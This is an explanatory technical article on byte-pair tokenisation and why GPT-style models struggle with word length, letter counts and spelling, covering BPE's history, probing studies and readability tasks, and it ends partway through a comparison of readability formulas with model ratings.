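# Byte-pair tokenisation and letter-level text analysis: why GPT-style models misjudge word length, letter presence and spelling, and what to do about it

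## How byte-pair encoding turns text into tokens

A large language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a separate program first cuts the text into fragments, called tokens, and passes the model one number for each, so the model works with these numbers instead of letters. Most developers choose the fragments with a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE works well for most purposes, but it makes some simple questions harder than they look, such as how long a word is, whether it contains a given letter, or how to spell it.

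The best-known case is "How many r's are in the word *strawberry*?" The answer is three. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) cites it as a question that GPT-4o, released that year, answered wrongly. ChatGPT's usual wrong answer was two. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the plain question correctly, but slight variations, such as a misspelt *strawberry* with an extra r, could still cause errors. The same paper presents evidence that developers had trained some models on the strawberry question, so a correct answer is now a poor test of whether a model can count letters.

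### What the model receives

GPT-4 receives the ten-letter word *strawberry* as three numbers, 496, 675 and 15717, which stand for the fragments *str*, *aw* and *berry*. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) takes this split from OpenAI's tokeniser page, and Liang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*, gives the same fragments and numbers.

A character is a single written sign, such as a letter, digit, punctuation mark, space or emoji. Computers store characters as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, by far the most common way of doing this, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and up to four for other characters. The sample paragraph in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), which includes some emoji and decorative letters, has 533 characters and takes up 608 bytes.

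A token is a fragment of text, from one byte to a whole word or more, that the model receives as a single number. The tokeniser is the fixed program that splits text into tokens before the model runs and turns the model's output tokens back into text. The vocabulary is the list of a model's tokens, each with its own number. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which about 30 to 40 per cent are pieces of words and most of the rest are complete words.

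The numbers themselves carry no meaning. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* points out that tokens 9906 and 9907 are only neighbours in a list. The model uses each number to look up the token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of learned numbers, often several thousand long, that represents the token inside the model. Training adjusts the embeddings so that tokens from similar contexts end up with similar ones. It also ties the model permanently to its tokeniser, because the model learns only what that tokeniser's numbers stand for.

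So the input for *berry* is the number 15717, which does not show the word's letters. The question can still be answered. The count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token in its finite vocabulary. How much of this models learn in practice is disputed, and Xu and Ma deny that tokenisation causes the counting errors at all.

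### The training procedure

Developers build a vocabulary once, before they train the model, by running BPE over a large body of text (the corpus). The procedure is short:

1. Split every word of the corpus into single characters. These characters are the first entries in the vocabulary.
2. Count every pair of adjacent tokens across the whole corpus.
3. Take the most frequent pair, add it to the vocabulary as a new token, and replace every occurrence of the pair with that token.
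4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary has reached the size the developers want.

The procedure outputs the vocabulary and the list of merges in the order it found them. The order matters because the tokeniser later applies the merges to new text in the same order.

A toy corpus contains *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. The pair *e + s* occurs in *newest* and *widest*, so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair *s + t* also has a count of 9. When pairs tie, the algorithm merges the one that occurs first in the corpus, so it starts with *e + s*. Seven merges give the following.

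| Merge | Count | *low* ×5 | *lower* ×2 | *newest* ×6 | *widest* ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| n + e | 6 | low | low e r | ne w est | w i d est |
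| ne + w | 6 | low | low e r | new est | w i d est |
| new + est | 6 | low | low e r | newest | w i d est |

The corpus has shrunk from 79 tokens to 29, and the vocabulary has grown from 10 letters to 17 entries. Each merge changes the pair counts for the next round. At the start, *w + e* occurred 8 times, close behind the most frequent pairs. After the first merge it occurred only twice, because the *e* that followed the *w* in *newest* had become part of *es*. The procedure never revisits earlier merges to check whether another order would have given better fragments.

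To encode a word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in order. For *newest*, the merges build *es*, *est*, *ne* and *new*, then join *new* and *est* into a single token. *Lowest* never occurs in the corpus, but the same merges build *est* and *low*. No merge joins these, so the word is encoded as two tokens, *low + est*.

If the entries are numbered, with 0 to 9 for the letters in order of appearance and 10 to 16 for the merges, *lowest* becomes 13, 11 and *newest* becomes 16. A reader can see that both words end in *est*, but the model's input does not show this. The ending is a separate token, 11, in *lowest* but part of token 16 in *newest*, and nothing about the number 16 connects it to 11. A model could still learn from other evidence that the words share an ending.

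Further merges hide more of a word's internal structure. Three more would build *wi*, *wid* and *widest*, after which *est* would appear as a separate token only in words missing from the corpus, such as *lowest*. Frequent words tend to become single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces.

### Splits from real tokenisers

Real vocabularies come from running the same procedure on far more text, and their tokens reflect frequency much more than grammar. OpenAI publishes its tokenisers in a software library called tiktoken, so anyone can check a split. In the table below, ␣ marks a space that belongs to the token. The long word comes from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), and the last five rows come from *BPE Tokenization using tiktoken*, a notebook on the University of North Carolina at Charlotte's website.

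| Text | Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry | GPT-4 | str + aw + berry |
| antidisestablishmentarianism | GPT-3 | ant + idis + establishment + arian + ism |
| antidisestablishmentarianism | GPT-4 | ant + idis + establish + ment + arian + ism |
| antidisestablishmentarianism | GPT-4o | ant + idis + est + ablishment + arian + ism |
| ␣loyalest | GPT-4 | ␣lo + y + ale + st |
| ␣drafting | GPT-4 | ␣drafting |
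| -drafting | GPT-4 | -d + raft + ing |
| ␣craaaazy | GPT-4 | ␣cra + aa + azy |
| ␣rrrracing | GPT-4 | ␣r + rr + r + acing |

Tokens often do not line up with syllables, prefixes or suffixes. All three OpenAI tokenisers split the prefix *anti* after *ant*. *Loyalest* ends in *est*, like *lowest*, but the GPT-4 tokeniser splits that ending and puts its *e* in the token *ale*.

Other companies' tokenisers split text differently again. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that the same long word takes 4 to 9 tokens depending on the model, and that models in the same family often share a tokeniser, as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 do. A statement about how "ChatGPT" splits a word therefore needs to include the tokeniser's name.

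Joining the fragments of a published example is an easy way to check it, because decoding has to return the original text exactly. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the split of *strawberry* as *str*, *raw* and *berry*. Together these spell *strrawberry*, with four r's, so no tokeniser can have produced them. The split is probably a misprint for *st + raw + berry*, which *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives as typical without naming a tokeniser. That version does spell the word, and it may well be correct for a model other than GPT-4.

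How many tokens a word takes depends mostly on how common it is. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Roberts and colleagues tested the rule and called it an oversimplification. For the 5,000 most frequent English words, the Claude and Gemini tokenisers averaged well above 0.75 words per token, so most of these words were single tokens. For words drawn at random from a large dictionary, the average across models was 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), the GPT-4 tokeniser has a single token for *trumpet* (with the space before it) but none for *flugelhorn*.

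### Spaces, capitals and typing errors

Small changes to the text can change the split, including some that a human reader would hardly notice.

Spaces affect how almost every word in running text is tokenised. OpenAI's tokenisers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word in the middle of a sentence is a different string from the same word at the very start of a text. *Red*, *red* and *␣red* are three different strings, and a tokeniser can give each its own number. An older OpenAI help page lists *␣red* as 2266 and *␣Red* as 2296. The numbers don't show that the two tokens are related, so the model has to learn from their use that they are the same word and contain the same letters apart from the capital.

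Punctuation before a word can break it up more than a space does. In the notebook's examples, *drafting* is one token after a space, but in *contract-drafting* it is split across *-d*, *raft* and *ing*. Someone who checks a word on its own in a tokeniser tool, then sends it to the model in quotation marks or after a hyphen, may have checked the wrong split. The same caution applies to *str + aw + berry*, which is how the bare word splits with no space in front.

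A typing error usually breaks a word into more pieces, because the misspelt string is rarer than the correct one and the merges that would have built the whole word no longer fit. For example, the four r's of *rrrracing* are split across three tokens, *␣r*, *rr* and *r*, which are followed by *acing*. Similarly, *craaaazy* becomes *cra*, *aa* and *azy*, so counting its a's means knowing that the first token has one, the second two and the third one. These boundaries can't be guessed by looking at the word, so the only safe way to find a split is to run the tokeniser.

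Outside English, a token can be smaller than a character. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of お誕生日おめでとう, Japanese for "happy birthday", which has nine characters. The GPT-3 tokeniser splits it into 14 tokens, several of which are fragments of a character's bytes that mean nothing by themselves. The GPT-4o tokeniser produces 8 tokens. One covers two characters (生日), while another character (誕) is still split in two.

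### From file compression to GPT-2

Byte-pair encoding is older than GPT-style models and began as a way to save disk space. *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) describes a scheme that finds the most common pair of adjacent bytes in a file, replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file does not use, and repeats. In the article's example, the string ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, then XYYD when Y replaces XC. A new symbol can contain earlier ones, and Gage called this nesting the method's real power. For example, ten replacements shrink a run of 1,024 identical bytes to a single byte. The scheme stops when no pair is frequent enough or no unused bytes remain. A table of the replacements goes at the front of the compressed file so that a small program can reverse them.

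Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) applied the idea to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had fixed lists of some 30,000 to 50,000 words and treated any other word as unknown. This was a particular problem for German, which forms compounds freely; the paper's example is the word for a sewage water treatment plant. Of 100 rare words they examined in their German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A system could often translate or copy such words piece by piece if it had the pieces.

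They therefore kept Gage's merging but used it to build a vocabulary, with the number of merges, the only setting, controlling its size. They merged characters instead of bytes, never merged across word boundaries, and marked the end of each word so that the original spacing could be restored. The toy corpus above comes from their sample code, with the end-of-word marks removed. Translation using these pieces scored up to 1.1 BLEU points higher from English to German, and up to 1.3 higher from English to Russian, than a system that fell back on a dictionary for unknown words. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The gain was modest, but the dictionary was no longer needed.

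A vocabulary that starts from characters can only encode the characters it contains. The toy tokeniser above cannot encode *best*, because the corpus has no *b*. Starting from every character in Unicode (the standard list of the world's characters) would have solved this, but it would have required more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. GPT-2's tokeniser instead started from the 256 possible bytes (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Every text is a sequence of bytes, so the tokeniser can encode any string, if necessary one byte at a time.

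Plain merging over bytes wasted vocabulary entries on near-duplicates such as *dog.*, *dog!* and *dog?*, so Radford and colleagues barred merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces because this compressed the text much better, which is why so many tokens start with *␣*. The GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special marker for the end of a text. GPT-4's has about 100,000 and GPT-4o's about 200,000.

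### Why developers keep it

Subword tokens, which can be smaller than a word, are a compromise between using one token per character and one token per word. Anthropic's tutorial uses the example "The tokenizer rocks." This sentence becomes 20 tokens if each character is a token, and 4 if each word is a token and the full stop is counted separately. Subword tokenisation produces 5 because it splits *tokenizer* into *␣token* and *izer*.

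Using whole words as tokens would give the shortest input, but no list of words is ever complete. New names, technical terms and other words keep appearing, and Barolo cites a linguistic pattern in which the number of different words in a text grows roughly with the square root of its length. BPE uses a few extra tokens for an unfamiliar word, and the model still receives all of it.

Splitting text into single characters or bytes would also avoid unknown tokens, and it would put every letter in the input, but the input would be longer. In the standard design, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the number of pairs to process grows with the square of the length. At four characters per token, a passage of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs. Split into 4,000 single characters, the same passage has about 8 million, sixteen times as many. Longer input also uses up more of the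 limited span of text that a model can take in at once, and it makes training and every later use more expensive.

Before GPT-2, Radford and colleagues also found that standard byte-level models performed worse on their own web data than models with larger units. Karpathy and Turgutlu write that feeding raw bytes to a model would be ideal, but that the designs that make this computationally practical still needed to be confirmed by several groups at sufficient scale.

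## What a model learns about the letters inside its tokens

Tokenisation preserves the letters in a word, so later computation could recover them, but they are hard for a language model to reach. The model has to learn each token's spelling from indirect evidence and then apply it to the question. How hard this is varies with the model, the word and the question. The common remark that language models can't see letters confuses this difficulty with a loss of information. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, makes the same distinction between preserved and accessible information, and proves that tokenisation preserves letter counts.

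### Letter counts survive tokenisation

Write #r(s) for the number of times the letter r occurs in a string s. If a tokeniser splits a text into the fragments s₁ to sₙ, then

#r(s₁s₂…sₙ) = #r(s₁) + #r(s₂) + … + #r(sₙ)

Each r in the text lies in exactly one fragment, so adding up the counts from all the fragments counts every r once. The same holds for any ASCII character (the basic set of 128 that includes the unaccented English letters), because UTF-8 stores each of these as a single byte, and a byte can't be split between two tokens. The sum can be wrong for a character such as 誕, which the GPT-4o tokeniser splits in two.

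Here is the sum for GPT-4's split of *strawberry*, with the letter e and the word length added:

| Token | r | e | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| str | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| aw | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| berry | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Such a table for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 26 letters would have 5.2 million entries. That is small compared with current models, which have billions of parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model).

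Boman reports no experiments, and the result doesn't show what any particular model has learned. To answer correctly at once, a model needs the right entries for the tokens, a way to add them up across tokens, and an output that matches the total, and it can lack any of these.

A language model can add up character information across tokens, at least for lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how a model keeps a running count of the characters in a line of text. The length of each token can be read from its embedding. Several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, each contribute part of the count, and their outputs sum to the total. The count is already fairly accurate after the first layer. It helps the model predict line breaks in fixed-width text, but knowing the number of r's in a word rarely helps it predict ordinary text.

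### How much spelling the embeddings hold

Researchers test for letter knowledge with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's internal numbers, such as whether a token contains the letter a. The researchers then test it on tokens that were not in its training data. If it does well, the numbers must contain the information in some form. But the model may not use that information, because a probe can learn from a pattern that has no effect on the rest of the network.

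Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to write out a token's full spelling from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 example tokens, the probe spelled 32.9 per cent of unseen tokens exactly right for GPT-2 Medium, and 31.8 per cent for RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it spelled none correctly. Some of the successes depended on similar tokens among the examples, as when learning *dog* helps the probe spell *dogs*. When Itzhak and Levy removed similar tokens and other forms of the same word from the examples, GPT-2 Medium's score fell to 16.5 per cent.

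*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) set an easier task, saying whether a token contains a given letter. Half of the tokens did, so guessing scores about 50. The headline result was 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarised this by saying that even the best models are wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

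Kaushal and Mahowald's average of 93.7 was probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the test and concluded that the headline scores cover only the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's letter-by-letter results fit this explanation. Rare letters such as j, q and z scored above 93, but the vowels a, e, o and u scored between 83 and 86, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average. Sato and Sasano also controlled for length, because long tokens contain more letters and a probe that detects only length will therefore beat guessing.

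| Model | Headline score, 2022 | All letters, 2026 | All letters, token lengths matched, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT-base-uncased | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

The 2022 column gives F1 scores, which account for both missed letters and false alarms, and the 2026 columns give accuracy. The two measures are roughly comparable on balanced data. Even on the strictest figures, GPT-J's embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling, but a probe still misjudges about one case in six.

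A model probably doesn't need this knowledge for ordinary text. Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings to encode spelling before training the rest of the model, and a fresh probe could then spell 93.5 per cent of unseen tokens. They trained RoBERTa-Large from these embeddings and compared it with a copy trained from random ones. After the first 1,000 training steps, the two models' validation losses (a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text) never differed by more than 0.01.

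### How ordinary text teaches spelling

The most obvious sources of letter knowledge are text that spells words out, such as "t h e", and lists of words in alphabetical order. Kaushal and Mahowald found little evidence that either was the main source for GPT-J. People spell out frequent words most often, so if models learned mainly from spelled-out words, frequent tokens should be the easiest to probe. If anything, rare tokens were slightly easier. If models learned mainly from alphabetical lists, the first letter should be much easier to detect than the others. The probe detected 95.2 per cent of first letters and 94.5 per cent of second letters, so lists can account for only a little.

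Variation in how the tokeniser splits a word looks more promising. Kaushal and Mahowald give these GPT splits of one word:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| dictionary | d + ictionary |
| ␣dictionary | ␣dictionary |
| dictionaries | d + iction + aries |
| ␣dictionaries | ␣diction + aries |
| dicionary (misspelt) | d + icion + ary |

All five strings turn up in similar contexts, and a model predicts text better if it treats them as related. Learning how the tokens are spelled is a more general solution than learning each link separately, because it also covers splits missing from the training data. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated from a sample of web and book text that a long word has over 200 splits, counting its inflected forms and misspellings.

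They tested the idea on simple word embeddings, which take much less computation to train than a language model. They replaced some words' normal splits with random ones made of valid tokens, so that *schematics* became *schema + tics* instead of *sche + mat + ics*. The probe's score rose from 63.2 with normal splitting to 66.0 when they split 5 per cent of words this way, a small effect in the direction the idea predicts. At 50 per cent it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in a small corpus.

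Sato and Sasano separated further sources of letter knowledge by training a small GPT-style model on altered versions of the same web text. Training on the unaltered text gave a letter-presence accuracy of 66.7 per cent.

The tokeniser's merge rules alone give a model some information about letters. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter at random, so that no word kept its spelling from one occurrence to the next, and the probe still scored 58.2. With whole words as tokens it scored 50.0, which is chance level. The information comes from the boundaries between tokens. If the tokeniser merges t and h early, a token ending in t will seldom come directly before one beginning with h, and over billions of tokens the rarity of such pairs becomes evidence about letters.

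English spelling rules contribute as well. In another run, Sato and Sasano cut all words into three-letter pieces, so that *enterprise* became *ent + erp + ris + e*. The probe scored 50.1 for pieces at the start of a word, no better than guessing. It scored 80.3 for later pieces, because the letters before a piece limit what can follow. For example, *ck* usually comes after a short vowel.

Meaning and grammar give weaker clues to a word's letters. Words that begin with *sl*, such as *slip* and *slide*, tend to have related meanings, and most adverbs end in *ly*. The probe scored 61.2 when the tokens were whole words, and 57.3 when grammatical endings were also removed from the training text. Kaushal and Mahowald had found that a word's part of speech and similar labels predict its letters somewhat better than chance, mostly for s and y.

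A model mostly learns from these clues which letters a token is likely to contain. An adverb probably has a y, for example, but being an adverb doesn't determine how many l's it has. Both sets of training experiments used small models, and Sato and Sasano note that they could not rule out the influence of word lists and spelling rules in the training text.

### Why the knowledge comes late and unevenly

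People seldom write down how a word is spelled, since any reader can see it. Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, express this as low mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. For the context X around a word and the word's characters C, it is

I(X; C) = E[ log( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

where E is the average over the corpus. If contexts and spellings were independent, p(x, c) would equal p(x) p(c), the logarithm would be zero, and no amount of reading would teach spelling. Cosma and colleagues argue that for tokenised text the value is close to zero. The clues that Sato and Sasano found show that it is not exactly zero.

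To observe this learning, Cosma and colleagues built 19 synthetic tasks, 7 that manipulate whole words and 12 that manipulate characters. A word task might remove every second word of a sentence. A character task might remove every r, reverse the letters, or capitalise every third letter. None involves counting. The vocabularies consisted of single characters and between 256 and 32,768 random strings, all 4, 6 or 8 letters long. An altered word no longer matched any token and was split into single characters, so the model could learn spellings only by connecting input tokens with output characters. The random strings also removed any clues from English spelling and meaning.

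Word tasks were easy. On character tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly, and the rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. A model with 10 million parameters and 8,192 four-letter tokens had not reached it after 750,000 training steps. The times for larger models were:

| Parameters | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 180,000 steps | 260,000 steps |
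| 150 million | 81,000 steps | 110,000 steps |

Cosma and colleagues explain the timing with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. In their account, the model learns links between tokens and letters one at a time, and its ability appears when enough of them are connected. The theory predicts that the waiting time grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the wait by about 1.4. The factors in the table are 1.44 and 1.36.

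Sato and Sasano saw no such jump. In their small GPT-style model, letter-presence accuracy was already 61.4 per cent at the first checkpoint and rose gradually to 66.7. Part of the difference is probably due to the scoring. Cosma and colleagues counted an answer only if the whole output sentence was exactly right, so a model that had partly learned many spellings could still score zero. They acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which the curves for softer measures turned at the same points. Both results can hold, because a model picks up hints about letters early and much later has enough of them to carry out an exact operation.

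Sato and Sasano's probe of the same small model scored 80.4 per cent on tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3 per cent on tokens of seven or more, which made up 43 per cent of the tokens tested. Common words tend to become long single tokens, so the words people ask about most may be among those whose spelling the model has learned least well.

When Cosma and colleagues switched to Wikipedia sentences and the real tokenisers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, their standard model did not learn the character tasks at all. This result does not necessarily apply to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger and train on far more text.

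### Where the network puts a spelling together

Models can spell out a word much better than their embeddings suggest. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four open models of about seven billion parameters to spell out single tokens of at least five letters, after three worked examples. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens completely right, and Amber-6.7B, the weakest of the four, 58.9 per cent. All four got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time, but accuracy declined for later letters.

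They then trained probes to name the letter at each position from the token's embedding. In three of the models, the probe got the first letter right more than 80 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell with each later position, and faster than the model's own accuracy did. In Amber, the model with the smallest vocabulary, the probe did much worse even on the first letter. So the embeddings can't be the only source of the spelling.

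Next they probed each layer of the network while the model was spelling. Probe accuracy was fairly good in the early layers of most models, then dipped, then rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer, which is a little under halfway up in LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, this layer also attended most strongly to the token being spelled. The probes were almost perfect near the top.

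That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top layer has to contain the next letter if the model is about to write it. The probe can also use the letters already written, and after l-a-n-g-u-a-g the next letter is nearly certain. Better evidence comes from an ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a network and measure the effect. Hiraoka and Inui disabled the 100 most influential neurons for each position in LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and substantially from the third onwards, so these neurons contribute to the spelling and do not merely reflect it.

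Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested how much letter information is present in a word's tokens without a question and how much appears only because of one. They probed the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.*, and compared the results with those from the end of a prompt that asks for, say, the last letter. For each task, they also built a baseline from predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it, and counted only the probe's performance above that baseline.

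In all 16 open models tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a word's tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70 per cent of this signal was already in the embedding, and the signal did not reliably grow with model size. Asking the question added a further signal in the later layers, which did grow with model size. For the last letter, the smallest model had less information at the point of answering (0.257 above the floor) than at the word itself (0.307), while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had more at the point of answering (0.434 against 0.344).

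For word length, by contrast, the probe did no better than the floor at the word's own tokens. With the question and three examples in the prompt, it reached 0.383 above the floor at the point of answering. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model computes length when asked. The floor was strict because it came from a predictor that had information about which letters the word contains, and that alone gives a good estimate of its length. The result therefore doesn't contradict the token lengths that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found in embeddings.

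### What happens to a letter count before the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) traces letter counts through open LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so guessing would score 33 per cent, and the models did little better. Qwen2.5-3B answered 1 almost every time, while LLaMA-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly whatever the word.

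Probes trained to predict the count did far better. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy in the early layers was above 90 per cent for single tokens. It stayed above 80 per cent at the last token of the word, where the network has combined the tokens, but stayed below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Probes could recover the counts even for questions that the models got wrong.

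These figures probably overstate what the models know about letters. Datta and colleagues argue that they need no control tasks because no test word appears in the probe's training data. Acharya and colleagues reply that keeping the words separate prevents memorising, but a probe can still use shortcuts such as word length, since long words contain more of most letters. In their own counting tasks, probes beat the word-only floor only on examples chosen to make such shortcuts useless. Shortcuts may not explain everything, however. If the possible counts were 0 to 3 in equal numbers, a probe that could detect only whether the letter was present would score 50 per cent, well short of 80.

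Datta and colleagues examined the later layers with the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the network ended there. The gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the correct answer widened in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and by about 7 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Datta and colleagues call this suppression, meaning that the last layers override a correct count that earlier layers had worked out.

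The word may be too strong. Datta and colleagues calculated the gap only for questions that the models answered wrongly, so it had to be positive by the end. It also widens when a wrong answer gains probability and the correct answer's probability stays the same. The measurements show that the push towards a default answer comes late, but not that the correct answer was ahead until then.

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, which tests cause and effect more directly. They ran the model on a prompt, then on an altered version with a different word or letter, and copied one internal state from the original run into the altered one. The measure is

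restored = (Δpatched − Δaltered) / (Δoriginal − Δaltered)

where Δ is the model's score for the original prompt's correct count minus the average score of the two leading wrong ones. A value of 1 means that the copied state brought back the original preference completely, 0 that it had no effect, and a negative value that it made things worse. No attention head stood out as the carrier of letter information. Small restorations, under 5 per cent, were scattered over many layers, while one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative effect of 10 to 15 per cent.

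Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a different explanation for similar failures, based on tasks in which the items to be counted appear in the prompt. Probes recovered the count from the middle layers almost perfectly. But a model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a stored list of numbers for that token, and the direction in which the state changed as the count rose was nearly at right angles to the lists for the digits. A higher count therefore hardly changed the scores of *2* or *3*. On this account, the model fails because its output never responded properly to the count, so nothing needs to suppress it. Retraining only the digit lists raised accuracy to between 60.7 and 100 per cent across four tasks when the model had to answer with a single digit, but accuracy was 0 per cent when it could write freely.

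*SubTokenTest* (2026) used a probe to read letter counts from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, layer by layer. How much the probe could recover depended heavily on the kind of string, which may partly explain why models do worse on text with scanning errors than on clean words.

The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Datta and colleagues found the same late failure in their 7-to-9-billion-parameter models as in the smaller ones, and instruction tuning did not remove it. Acharya and colleagues found that larger models hold more of the relevant information at the point of answering, but that the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers shows no consistent trend with size. Neither study tested models with more than 14 billion parameters.

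## Which text-analysis tasks depend on letters

Most text analysis is about what words mean, and for that a model doesn't need to see letters. Tokenisation matters little for any task that could be done by someone who knows what every word in a text means and can tell the words apart, but cannot see how they are spelled. That person could name the topic of an article, judge whether a review is favourable, or summarise a contract, but could not say which reviews contain a word of more than twelve letters.

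Some tasks have to be split before the test works. For "list the emotion words that begin with s", the assistant could find the emotion words but not pick out those that begin with s. Names, phone numbers and product codes fail the test almost by definition, because they have little or no meaning for the assistant to use.

When a task fails the test, the next step is to name the ability it needs. These are the main ones, with *berry* as the example:

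| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling | Write *berry* one letter at a time |
| Rebuilding | Join b, e, r, r, y into a word |
| Length | How many letters does *berry* have? |
| Presence | Does it contain an r? |
| Counting | How many r's does it contain? |
| Position | What is its third letter? |
| Substitution | Replace every r with l |

The test shows whether a task needs letters, but it doesn't predict whether a particular model will fail at it. A strong model may well answer a single question about letters correctly. But analysing a text usually means asking the same question about every word, so even a model with a low error rate can make several mistakes. If a model is right about 98 per cent of words and its errors are independent, it gets all the words in a 100-word text right only 13 per cent of the time.

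### Measuring form and readability

Calculating average word length or letter frequencies requires counting the letters in every word of the text. A literature search found no study that measured how accurately language models compute either over a whole passage. The likely error is a plausible figure that was not calculated from the text. Stylometry, which uses measurable habits of style to work out who wrote something, depends only partly on letters. The assistant could count how often an author uses *the* or *of*, but not how often the letters *th* occur together.

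Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from surface features. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which gives a result in US school grades:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A passage of 100 words with 8 sentences and 150 syllables has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 7.0. If a model counts 160 syllables instead, the grade rises to 8.2, so overcounting by one syllable in every ten words adds more than a grade. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) explains that the Automated Readability Index and the Coleman–Liau Index use average word length instead of syllables, so they depend on letters directly.

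Judging a text's difficulty without a formula is a different task, and the assistant could do most of it. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) tested ten open models on 14 collections of texts whose difficulty people had rated or compared. An earlier method, which only asks the model for a rating, beat the best formula on just 6 collections. Grossman and Chen improved it by giving the model the raters' scale and averaging over the model's likely ratings. They then combined the model's rating with a formula's, giving the model more weight when it reported more confidence. The combination beat the formulas on all 14 collections and the model alone on 11.

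Researchers still mostly use formulas to measure readability. Grossman and Chen searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that applied a readability measure and found 337 that used formulas and five that prompted a language model.

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) compared five open models with readability formulas on four text collections. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that a method orders the texts by difficulty exactly as the official levels do, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The model figures are for Qwen3.5-9B, which reasoned before answering and saw one example text per level.

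| Collection | Best formula | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela (news rewritten for US grades 2–12) | 0.948 | 0.788 |
| OneStopEnglish (articles at three learner levels) | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| WeeBit (texts for ages 7–16) | 0.649 | 0.719 |
| Učbeniki (Slovene school textbooks) | 0.442 | 0.753 |

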